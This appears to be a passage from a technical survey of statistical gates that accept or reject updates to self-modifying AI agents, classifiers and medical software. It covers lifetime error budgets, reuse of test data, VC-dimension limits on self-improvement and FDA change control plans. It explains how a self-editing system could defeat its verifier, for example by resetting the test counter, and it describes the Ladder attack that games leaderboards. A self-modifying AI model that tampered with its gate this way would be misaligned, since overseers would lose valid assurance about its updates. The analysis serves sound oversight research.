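Hoeffding's inequality also does not account for how often the two versions disagree. If they give different results on only 10% of tasks, a test that counts the wins on those tasks needs far fewer pairs. By a normal approximation, detecting a gain of 0.05 then takes about 420 pairs at the first test and 1,700 at the thousandth. The figures in the table are therefore conservative, and small edits that leave most behaviour unchanged may need much less testing.

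### Simulated runs

Wu and colleagues began with a problem small enough that they could know every correct answer. A program calculated 36 integrals with Simpson's rule, which approximates a curve by short arcs. It succeeded on an integral if its error was at most 0.001. Each update changed the number of arcs by moving one or two places along a list of seven settings. The table compares four rules for accepting updates, each over 2,000 runs.

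| Rule | Runs with a false commitment | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after screening | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Confirm each candidate at 5% | None | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| SGM | None | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | None | 47.22% | 0 |

SGM removed the false commitments, all of which had occurred in runs with at least one strictly harmful update. With no errors in 2,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.19%. SGM used 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening and raised the final success rate by less than two percentage points. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. When Wu and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.0001, screening alone made no false commitments and reached the same success rate as SGM.

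In a second set of simulations, which made the trade-off sharper, the proposer offered an update in each of 40 rounds with a strong gain, a weak gain of 0.05, no effect or a loss of 0.10. Confirmation could use up to 512 pairs. Across four settings, false commitments occurred in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs with a separate 5% test, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under SGM.

Nearly all the errors that SGM avoided were acceptances of updates with no effect. The separate tests accepted a harmful update in at most one run out of 2,000 in each setting. SGM also accepted fewer useful updates. When strong gains were worth 0.25, it accepted an average of 5.03 beneficial updates per run, compared with 5.36 for the separate tests, and used about 20% more pairs. When they were worth only 0.10, it accepted 0.32 instead of 1.30, and the final score rose by about a quarter as much. A developer would want this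 tradeoff only if updates with no effect on the score could do damage that the score doesn't measure.

The shrinking error levels explain part of the loss. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a confirmation test accepts a true gain of 0.10. They also applied the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the best that any test could do with 512 pairs of this kind.

| Error level | SGM's betting test | Best possible test |
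|---|---|---|
| 5%, no lifetime budget | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First test | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Second test | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth test | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth test | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The test was weak partly because SGM staked a fifth of its wealth each time, which is too much for a candidate that wins only 55% of the time. At that rate, the wins and losses roughly cancel, and the wealth has no tendency to grow. Spreading the stake over six bet sizes reduced the power further, to 1.7% at the tenth test. The limit of 512 pairs was the larger obstacle, because even the best test would accept only one in seven such improvements by then. By the Hoeffding condition, about 3,700 pairs would give 90% power.

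Cai and colleagues found a similar shortage of evidence with a real agent. A language model proposed 288 changes to the program it used to solve Python problems. In repeated runs on separate tasks, about a third of the changes appeared to meet the target for improvement, though with wide uncertainty. The gate had only 48 validation tasks in each of four settings, and it accepted two changes. It rejected one candidate whose improvement was supported by further runs. That candidate had an estimated gain of 0.146 on the tasks the old version had failed, but its lower confidence limit was 0.038, below the target of 0.05.

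ZayxShawn avoided this loss by giving every candidate its own 5% error level, with no lifetime limit. In a test with one large improvement hidden among noisy proposals, 30% to 42% of the changes accepted by a greedy gate were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement in all five runs, while a stricter correction across rounds sometimes missed it. A schedule such as B/[k(k+1)] doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance, contrary to ZayxShawn's objection to error spending. With a constant level of 5%, a long run of useless proposals would exhaust any lifetime budget.

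### Two updates to an image classifier

The revised work also includes one run with a real neural network. Wu and colleagues trained a small image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They then continued training three copies at different learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and sent the best copy to the gate. The gate drew 25,000 photographs at random, with replacement, from a pool of 49,968.

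The candidate alone was right on 3,941 of these draws, and the incumbent alone on 954. The gate committed the candidate, and the next three copies started from it. The second candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points better during development, but it alone was right on 401 draws and the incumbent alone on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent. On a separate set of 12,804 photographs, the committed update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected candidate was 0.04 points better than the version it would have replaced.

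Each confirmation took about 31 seconds of computation, compared with 70 minutes to train the three copies. In a system that edits its prompts, testing would take most of the effort, because writing an edit takes only moments.

The run shows that the protocol can accept one update, continue from it and refuse the next. It provides little evidence about lifetime risk, since testing each update separately at the 5% level would have led to the same two decisions, and the certificate covers only accuracy on that pool of photographs. The two tests used two-thirds of the lifetime error budget.

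The revision no longer counts some of the certified gains reported in the 2025 version. A gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100, another image task, came from comparing different baselines, and the matched pairs show a gain of 1.54 points. For two other tasks, the published confidence limits were below zero, so they did not support the acceptances.

### Average scores and the protected verifier

Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses in the tail of the distribution. Suppose a candidate raises the success rate by five percentage points but causes a disaster on one task in 10,000. If scores run from 0 to 1, the disasters lower the average by at most 0.0001, which is 1/500 of the gain. The first confirmation test, with 9,500 pairs, would include about one such task on average. The gate would very probably accept the candidate, which would be the correct decision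 by the gate's own definition.

If a developer made the score a measure of safety instead, SGM would reject every useful update that left safety unchanged, because it requires strict improvement. The usual alternative is to allow a small loss in each update, but these losses can add up, a problem medical regulators call bio-creep.

The proof also requires a protected verifier, which means updates can't change the score, the drawing of tasks, the acceptance rule or the record of how much error budget has been used. If an update could reset the test counter to 1, for instance, every later candidate could be tested at an error level of 2.5%, and the total would exceed any budget. The statistics can't detect such interference.

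Some working systems follow the same principle. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that edits the software around it but cannot alter its safeguards, which include isolated test environments, a filter that allows edits only to that software, and a scan of test runs for cheating. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows changes to the system's local evaluator, but only when its verdicts differ from those of a real-world evaluator, so the standard for correctness still comes from outside the loop.

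### Whether improvement can continue

Because its error levels shrink, a gate with a finite lifetime error budget B may eventually have to stop accepting updates. Wu and colleagues prove that it must if the likelihood ratio of each test's evidence can never exceed a fixed number C. In that case, the expected number of acceptances over an infinite lifetime is at most C × B.

The proof extends the bounded-ratio argument for classifiers. For each possible history, it compares the actual evidence with the evidence a no-gain candidate would produce, so the result holds even when candidates depend on earlier verdicts.

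For 512 observations that are each +1 or −1, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of when acceptances will stop. The theorem also does not apply if the gate collects more evidence at each test. With the sample sizes from the Hoeffding condition, the gate would accept at least 90% of gains of 0.05 at every test, no matter how many tests it runs.

The score's range sets a different limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a system can make at most twenty true gains of 0.05 without its score falling in between. An endless series of improvements must therefore consist of smaller and smaller gains, and by Hoeffding's condition, halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs needed. Cai and colleagues show that for any test, the number of evaluations needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the remaining distance to a perfect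 score. Moving to a harder set of tasks would make room for larger gains, but the guarantee that the score never falls wouldn't carry over to the new scale.

A developer could also relax the lifetime guarantee. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) mentions an approach that controls errors only within a moving window of time, so the error level used by a test becomes available again once the test leaves the window. This suits decisions whose effects fade, but a harmful update to a self-modifying system can remain in place long after the window has passed.

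### The same gate inside a working agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on SGM in an architecture called SEA. The language model stays frozen, and the agent edits its step limits, its strategy instructions and the point at which it must stop reading and start changing code. The gate runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same programming tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain that stays valid no matter when testing stops.

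SEA's gate then subtracts a penalty for the change in the distribution of rewards that the edit causes, because an agent that works differently may also meet different situations. But the size of the penalty depends on a constant that the developer has to choose, and Sengupta knows of no way to estimate that constant during a run with a valid guarantee. Each statistical component has a published proof, but Sengupta acknowledges that it is an open question whether the lifetime guarantee still holds when the agent proposes its own edits and changes the distribution it faces.

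Sengupta also replaces the spending schedule with one that gives the k-th test a share of the budget proportional to 1/(k ln²(k+1)), scaled so that the shares add up to 1. An obvious version without this scaling would overspend the budget by 69%. From about the 53rd test onwards, each test receives more than it would under SGM's schedule, but the practical effect is small. At the thousandth test, the Hoeffding condition requires about 23,200 pairs instead of 25,200.

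A larger difference is that SEA accepts an edit if the lower limit is above −0.02, so it certifies only that the edit loses no more than 0.02. In the worst case, fifty accepted edits could take the score from 1 to 0 without violating any certificate.

In Sengupta's experiment, the agent worked on 52 software problems and the gate never accepted an edit. With 52 pairs, even a fixed-sample Hoeffding test at SEA's first error level would need an observed gain of about 0.35 to accept one. The gated run solved 36 problems, compared with 29 for a control without the gate. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance, since the gate had changed nothing. If chance can produce a difference of seven, it could also produce the gain of five that Sengupta credits to the full system on the same model.

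The full system ran without the gate because the gate was slow. A round with the gate lasted about 90 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for the other scheduled components together. So the agent got its best controlled results with the lifetime error budget test switched off.

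## One fixed body of data behind many updates

Wu and colleagues' gate drew fresh tasks for every confirmation test. Fresh tasks can run out, particularly if each one needs an oracle label, so developers often test many candidates on the same items. The proposer then learns a little about those items from each verdict. Training data can also become inadequate if a system keeps enlarging the set of models it can represent. The system may eventually fit any training set, and a good fit is then no evidence of success on new cases. In both situations, the amount of data needed depends on how many different models the proposer could have ended up with.

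### What the verdicts give away

Suppose a test set has n items, and a candidate's score is the share it handles correctly. If the proposer fixed the candidate before anyone drew the items, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(score exceeds the true success rate by more than ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

A proposer that has seen earlier verdicts on the same items may have fitted its candidate to them, so the inequality no longer applies directly. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, get round this by counting every candidate the proposer might have submitted. Its first candidate depends on no verdicts. Its second depends on one verdict, so there are two possibilities, and its third depends on two verdicts, so there are four. Over k rounds there are fewer than 2ᵏ possible candidates, and none of them depends on which items the developer happens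 to draw. By the union bound,

P(any score is too high by more than ε) ≤ 2ᵏ × exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side to 5% gives

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n)),

which grows like √(k/n). A proposer that makes random choices gains nothing, because the argument holds for every outcome of those choices.

If the gate rarely accepts updates, most verdict histories can't occur. With at most 10 acceptances in a thousand verdicts, there are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible candidates, compared with about 10³⁰¹ without that limit. The table shows the resulting error for 10,000 items at 95% confidence.

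| Verdicts | Candidates listed in advance | Adaptive, at most 10 acceptances | Adaptive, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.066 | 0.59 |

Reuse can still save data. Keeping the error below 0.05 over 1,000 verdicts would take about two million items if every test used a fresh set. Reusing one set would take about 139,000, or 12,300 if the gate accepts at most 10 candidates.

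The same count applies to a safety test that a candidate must pass without a single failure. If a candidate passes on 10,000 fresh items, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.03%. After 100 verdicts on those items, this upper bound rises to 0.7%, and after 1,000 it rises to 7%. If every unsafe candidate fixed in advance would pass with probability β, one chosen after k verdicts could pass with probability up to 2ᵏ × β. The false acceptance rate measured on fresh items may therefore be far lower than the actual rate for a gate that reuses them.

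These are upper limits, but a determined proposer can get close to them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits k random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each item. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submitted lists, the combined list would score about 57% on the test set, even though every submitted list was a random guess. The attacker only needs to know whether each list scored above 50%, which is one bit per list, and never sees a test item.

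Ordinary analysis can have a similar effect. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 random features that had no relation to the labels. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label agreed between the two sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set, but its true accuracy was 50%.

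### Revealing less

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout method called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the test set. For each question, it compares the average on the analyst's training data with the average on the test set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the test average is close to it. If they differ by more, it returns the test average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when the allowance reaches zero.

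The noise provides differential privacy for the test items, since no single item can change the distribution of answers much, so an analyst can't fit closely to individual items. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number revealing a large disagreement grows more slowly than n². In the simulation with 10,000 random features, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When 20 of the features carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

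However, the simulation used less noise than the proof requires. For 1,000 questions, an allowance of 10 and an error of 0.05, the theorem needs about 69 million test items. Thresholdout returns numerical estimates, but for a gate that returns only verdicts, the counting argument shows that 12,300 items are enough.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reported score can improve only about 1/step times, so a short list of when it rose, and to what value, describes the whole history. This keeps the number of possible histories small even after many submissions.

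With a well-chosen step size, the Ladder's error over k submissions scored on n items grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 10,000 items, the theorem limits the error to about 0.16 after 1,000 submissions and 0.19 after a million. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if participants choose all submissions in advance.

A gate that worked like the Ladder would keep most of its information from the proposer as long as it accepted few updates. It would leak more if several copies of a system each kept their own best score on the same items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the number of items needed for M separate accounts at M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

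A gate that reported an accurate score for every candidate would face a harder limit. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs by Hardt, Steinke and Ullman that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution. The obstacle is computation, since slower algorithms can answer exponentially many. The Ladder avoids the obstacle because it has to be accurate only about the best submission so far and doesn't estimate the rest. (None of these methods helps if the proposer can predict the gate's verdicts by reading its code.)

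### How much overfitting to expect

The counting argument treats every possible history alike, but some ways of choosing a candidate use the test data much less than others. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure this with mutual information. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of candidate and the scores of all the candidates. If each score is an average over n items that count as 0 or 1, then

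average overstatement ≤ ½ × √(2I/n).

A proposer that ignores the scores has I = 0, so there is no bias. A proposer that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good candidates has I = ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and with 10,000 items the bias is at most 1.9 percentage points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the actual bias is about 1.6 points. If one candidate is much better than the rest, it scores highest on almost any test set, so the choice depends little on chance and the bias is smaller.

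A verdict carries at most ln 2 nats, so 1,000 verdicts allow an average bias of up to 0.19, nearly the same as in the table. If the gate accepts 1% of candidates, the limit falls to about 0.053. Both limits apply only to the average bias. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that the method doesn't show that large errors are improbable. A gate with a strict risk budget needs that stronger guarantee.

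Measured overfitting can be much smaller than these limits. Blum and Hardt reanalysed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on judging the quality of photographs. The public leaderboard used 3,600 items, and the final ranking used another 8,400 private ones. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, whereas overfitting would have made them do better. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats their best one are in effect running the Ladder.

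Zhang and Li's 2026 self-editing model, a more direct comparison, gained about one percentage point more on the gate's 500 problems than on separate ones. Selection could explain this gap, although the two sets may also differ in other ways. The gate chose among nine models, including the current one, in each of five generations, so I is at most 5 × ln 9, or 11 nats. Russo and Zou's formula then allows an average bias of up to 10 points, about ten times the observed gap. But five generations is a short run, and the proposer wasn't trying to exploit the test.

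### When the system can enlarge itself

A developer can keep test items hidden from the proposer, but a learner has to see its training data. The danger then depends on how many different patterns its models can fit. The usual measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of models can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least k" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single number either way, but no such rule gives "yes" for 3 and "no" for 5. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

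If a set of models has VC dimension K, then with 95% confidence every model in it satisfies

|true error − measured error| ≤ c × √((K + 3)/n),

where n is the number of examples and c is a constant. (The 3 is ln 20, rounded.) Here K has the same role as the number of verdicts in the earlier formula. With 10,000 examples, an edit that raises K from 50 to 51 increases √(K/n) from 0.0707 to 0.0714. A gate that examined this edit alone would have little reason to reject it. After 1,000 such edits the figure is 0.32, and after 10,000 it exceeds 1, so the training score no longer guarantees anything about new cases.

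The main theorem of *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) is that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if the VC dimension stays below some fixed number K in every version the system can reach. A set of models is learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some finite number of examples is enough whatever the distribution of the data.

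The "only if" part follows from a classical result that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the VC dimension. If the reachable versions have no common limit on VC dimension, no single number of examples is enough for all of them. For the "if" part, Wang and colleagues apply the error bound to all reachable models at once.

That step needs a stronger condition than the theorem states. Suppose each version of a system contains only two models, so its VC dimension is at most 1. One model does well on new cases but makes a few mistakes on the training data, and the other has memorised the training data. A system that picks the model that better fits this data will choose the memoriser. Each version is well within the limit, but different training sets lead to different memorisers, and the set of all these memorisers has infinite VC dimension. The proof avoids this problem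 by assuming that a single set of models, with bounded VC dimension, contains every model the system can reach. A developer therefore has to limit the combined set, not just each version.

Learning can also continue without this guarantee. A developer can list an endless series of ever larger model sets in advance and require stronger evidence for the later ones, much as a lifetime error budget gives later tests smaller error levels. The number of examples needed then depends on how far down the list the right model appears. The resulting guarantee is weaker, but it can hold even when the model sets grow without limit.

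### Two gates and five kinds of change

Wang and colleagues propose a policy with two gates. The capacity gate accepts a candidate only if it belongs to a set of models that the developer fixed in advance, with VC dimension at most K. The validation gate requires

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ),

where ε is the largest gap between true and measured error for any model in the set, and τ is an extra margin. The new model's true error is at most ε above its measured error, and the old model's is at most ε below. With high probability, every accepted edit therefore reduces the true error by at least τ.

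Because ε covers the whole set at once, the developer can reuse the validation data for any number of edits, as long as nobody chooses the set or the thresholds after seeing those data. To allow unlimited reuse, the policy restricts what the proposer may submit, whereas the Ladder restricts what the proposer learns.

The margin also limits progress, just as the score's range does for SGM. If the error starts at 30% and the best model in the set has an error of 10%, a τ of one percentage point allows at most 20 accepted edits. Wang and colleagues suggest raising K as more data arrive, and say this would allow "unbounded absolute improvement". But with a fixed τ, the gate can still accept at most 1/τ edits on any one task.

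Wang and colleagues divide self-modification into five kinds and relate each one to the set of reachable models.

| What changes | Example | Effect on learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Adding terms to a formula | Can destroy it by enlarging the set of models |
| Architecture | Adding layers to a network | Can destroy it in the same way |
| Algorithm | Changing the optimiser | Can't restore it if the VC dimension is infinite |
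| Substrate | Moving to another kind of machine | None between equivalent computers |
| Metacognition | Changing how the system selects edits | Can preserve it by enforcing a cap |

A change of substrate can do harm if the new machine has a fixed amount of memory. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least k" are easy to learn, but a machine with N memory states can store at most N of them, however much data it receives. Wang and colleagues analyse the five kinds of change one at a time, but note that changes of different kinds can multiply each other's effects, so a developer needs one cap for the whole system.

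They also prove that some systems will destroy their own learnability. The proof assumes that the system's utility rises with both its VC dimension and its fit to the data, and that an edit raising both is always available. Such a system will keep increasing its VC dimension. Without a direct reward for VC dimension, a system may still increase it past any limit if nothing prevents it, but the proof doesn't show that it must.

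### Experiments with polynomials

The experiments used small simulated tasks in which no agent rewrote itself. In the first, a program fitted polynomial models to 150 training examples, raising the degree step by step up to 30. One policy accepted any increase in capacity that didn't worsen the training loss and ended with a test error of 0.409. The two-gate policy ended at 0.350. Because 35% of the labels were randomly flipped, no model could have an expected error below 0.35, so the two-gate policy had essentially reached the limit.

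The capacity gate may have contributed nothing to this result. Its cap was 31, and a polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has 31 coefficients. If Wang and colleagues measured capacity by counting coefficients, every candidate was within the cap, and the result came entirely from the validation gate. The experiment also did not include unlimited growth, because the degree stopped at 30.

The validation gate worked only because the experiment used a small constant c in the error bound. With K = 31, 60 validation examples and c = 1, ε would be 0.75, and a candidate would have to improve by more than 1.5 on a scale that ends at 1. The experiment used c = 0.10 instead, which gives an ε of about 0.075, too small for a guarantee that covers every distribution. If 31 inputs were equally common and had coin-toss labels, the best-fitting model's validation accuracy would exceed its true accuracy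 by about 0.27 on average. The policy is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb in this experiment, but it doesn't have the proved guarantee.

The second experiment kept the set of models fixed and varied the length of training. For smooth losses, Wang and colleagues prove that the expected gap between training and test error is at most proportional to the sum of the step sizes divided by the number of training examples. One policy stopped training when this sum reached 2.5, and the other continued for 50,000 steps. Stopping early kept the gap smaller.

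### Why the bounds are pessimistic for neural networks

Large networks often predict well even though their VC dimension far exceeds what the bounds allow for the amount of training data. The bounds have to cover the worst distribution and the worst model in the set, but real data have structure, and training tends to find models that exploit it. Wang and colleagues suggest a constant times W × log W as a limit on the VC dimension of networks with a common type of unit, where W is the number of parameters. With both constants set to 1, a model with 7.6 billion parameters would need about 70 trillion validation examples to bring ε down to 0.05. The capacity gate would reject such a model from the start, so it couldn't be used to tell harmful edits from harmless ones.

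Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning routinely does better than the theory predicts. They argue that one oversized model may generalise well, but a system that expands hundreds of times accumulates risk that favourable training effects can't offset. Their evidence is the polynomial experiment, which can't show how a large network would behave after hundreds of expansions.

*Position*, a paper that builds on their theorem, argues that safety work should protect a system's ability to learn from correction as well as its present behaviour. Developers would find it hard to repair a system that could no longer learn reliably. The concern is reasonable, but the theorem shows only the loss of a worst-case guarantee. Developers would have to measure whether a particular system has become harder to correct, for instance by giving successive versions the same correction and comparing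 how well they learn it.

A developer can avoid the dependence on network size, at least for the validation gate. The counting argument gives an error bound that depends on the number of verdicts and not on the number of parameters, provided that the proposer learns about the validation items only through the verdicts. With 10,000 items and at most 10 acceptances in 1,000 verdicts, an ε of about 0.056 covers errors in both directions, even for a model with billions of parameters. An edit would then have to lower the measured error by at least 11 percentage points to pass. Improvements that large are rare in a mature system, so most useful edits would still need fresh data or a more sensitive paired test.

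## Regulators approving successive versions of medical software

A medical device in use can supply its gate with fresh test data, because new patients keep arriving. For many years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval, and reviewed later updates one at a time. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers agree on an update procedure in advance and then release updates without further review, but it did not specify how the gate should work. Feng, Emerson and Simon designed and compared several such gates in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019; published in *Biometrics* in 2021). They knew of no earlier work that directly addressed the problem. One of the simplest gates let a device get steadily worse even when every test gave the right answer.

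### How correct tests permit decline

Many useful updates may let a device work with a new scanner, for instance, or need fewer measurements, without making it more accurate. A gate for such updates can use a non-inferiority test, which checks that the candidate is not worse than the incumbent by more than a chosen margin. The gate estimates the candidate's accuracy minus the incumbent's and accepts the candidate if the lower confidence limit for this difference is above the negative of the margin. At an error level of 5%, a candidate that is worse by the full margin or more passes at most 5% of the time.

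If the margin is 0.5 percentage points and a candidate is 0.4 points worse than the incumbent, the gate should accept it, and with enough patients it nearly always will. The candidate then becomes the incumbent, so the next one only has to come within 0.5 points of a slightly worse version. If each update loses just under 0.5 points, 20 updates can take a device from 90% accuracy to just above 80%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which can also happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

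A lifetime error budget doesn't prevent this decline, because it limits only how often the gate accepts a loss larger than the margin, and no accepted update here loses that much.

Narrow margins slow the decline but need a lot of data. If two equally accurate versions disagree on 10% of patients, a test with 90% power needs about 34,000 patients for a margin of 0.5 percentage points, but only about 340 for a margin of 5 percentage points. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to prefer wide margins.

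Feng and colleagues use a stricter rule for devices with several performance measures, such as sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). An update is acceptable if no measure falls by more than its margin and at least one improves. This rule still permits bio-creep. With a margin of 5 points, one update could lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25, and the next could raise sensitivity by 1.25 points and lower specificity by 2.5. Both updates are acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

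### Six approval policies

In Feng and colleagues' set-up, the manufacturer proposes one new model at each time step, which might be a month. The manufacturer can use any method and learn from earlier verdicts. The gate tests each candidate only on data collected after it was proposed, and the candidate expires if it hasn't passed within a few steps.

| Policy | Comparison | Limit on errors |
|---|---|---|
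| Blind | None; accepts everything | None |
| Fixed | None; keeps the original | No updates |
| Baseline | Original version | 5% per test |
| Reset | Latest approved version | 5% per test |
| BAC | Every approved version | 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 steps |
| BABR | Every approved version | Same allowance, larger after proven improvements |

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to at least one previously approved version, so bio-creep counts as an error. If there are no bad approvals, no measure can fall more than one margin below its highest earlier value. In the example with a margin of 0.5 points, this limits the total loss to 0.5 points instead of 10.

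The gate can compare a candidate with many earlier versions without dividing the error level among the comparisons. It starts with the oldest version, runs each comparison at the candidate's full error level α, and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate should fail at least one comparison, so it can be approved only if it passes the first one it should fail by chance, which happens with probability at most α.

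BAC gives each candidate an error level and keeps the sum within a moving window of 15 steps at or below 0.2, so levels from earlier steps stop counting toward the limit. This doesn't guarantee safety over the software's lifetime, since BAC could make an average of two bad approvals over 150 steps and still stay within its limit. The proof also counts a bad approval only once, however long that version stays in use.

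Under BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", an approved version that proves superior to the last benchmark becomes the new benchmark, and the error allowance grows. Feng and colleagues chose not to increase the allowance with every approval, because a manufacturer could then raise it by switching back and forth between two versions, one with slightly better sensitivity and the other with slightly better specificity.

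### What the protection costs

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points. In the first simulation, the proposals followed the alternating pattern described above for 200 steps. In another, they improved for 15 steps and then alternated between 10 steps of decline and 10 of improvement. The last two columns cover a model retrained on a growing set of data, and a manufacturer whose proposals improved both measures by 4%. The averages cover the whole run, so they fall when a policy is slow to accept a good update.

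| Policy | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity | Large gains: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
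| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

Reset accepted about nine updates during the gradual decline and lost more than seven points of sensitivity, with a similar loss of specificity. Baseline avoided this because it compared every update with the original version. But when performance rose and then fell, the device lost about half of its gains under Baseline, since even a much worse version still compared well with the original. BAC and BABR did well and made no bad approvals in either case.

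The cost was delay. With growing data, every policy except Fixed ended with a sensitivity of at least 95%, but BAC's average was 9.7 points below that of accepting everything. Most of this gap came from testing at all, because Reset was already 8.2 points behind. The extra protection cost another 1.5 points. With large gains, BAC's average was 1.8 points below Reset's. (Feng and colleagues' text reports a 4% difference between the final versions approved by BABR and Reset, but their table of results has both finishing at 80.2%.)

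A guarantee with no time limit would make good candidates less likely to be accepted, because the gate would never recover the allowance it had used. For example, a test at the 5% error level might accept a good candidate 80% of the time. If BAC spreads its allowance of 0.2 evenly over 15 candidates, each gets an error level of about 1.3%, and the chance of acceptance drops to 61%. If the same allowance had to last forever, divided according to SGM's k(k+1) schedule, the chance would be 34% for the tenth candidate and 5% for the hundredth. Testing each candidate on more patients would restore the power, but a device collects data only as fast as hospitals use it.

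Feng and colleagues conclude that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without becoming much slower to approve good updates. For long-term error control with quick approvals, they suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic gate handling the updates in between.

The guarantees also assume that the patient population stays roughly constant. In one simulation, performance rose and fell in cycles, and every candidate was worse than the incumbent on average but better at certain times. BAC still accepted about 0.8 updates per run, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% when the original was kept. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses shifting populations.

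### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release the updates it covers without a new application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of its 2024 text of the same title. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises how the guidance applies to each main route to market.

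A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, and whether software will install them automatically. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

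The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer will probably need a new application before making a significant change outside the plan. If it skips a required application, the FDA can seize devices or seek an injunction.

In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The new version must have significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. This is essentially Feng and colleagues' rule for an acceptable update, with the original version as the baseline. The table compares the rest of their proposal with the 2024 text.

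| Feng and colleagues | FDA's 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rule fixed in advance | Same |
| Comparison with every approved version | Comparison with the original and the latest version |
| Limit on expected bad approvals | No total limit |
| Only data collected after the proposal | Separate test data, with safeguards if reused |
| No return to older versions | Manufacturers should consider criteria for a rollback |

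Comparing each candidate with the original prevents unlimited decline, but it doesn't protect later gains. With a margin of 0.5 points, a device that had improved from 80% to 90% could lose almost 0.5 points per update for 20 updates and still pass comparisons with both its predecessor and the original. Comparing it with every approved version would stop the decline at about 89.5%. The FDA's guidance doesn't specifically call for this, but a manufacturer could choose to do it, since the FDA's list of questions for manufacturers refers to previously validated versions in general.

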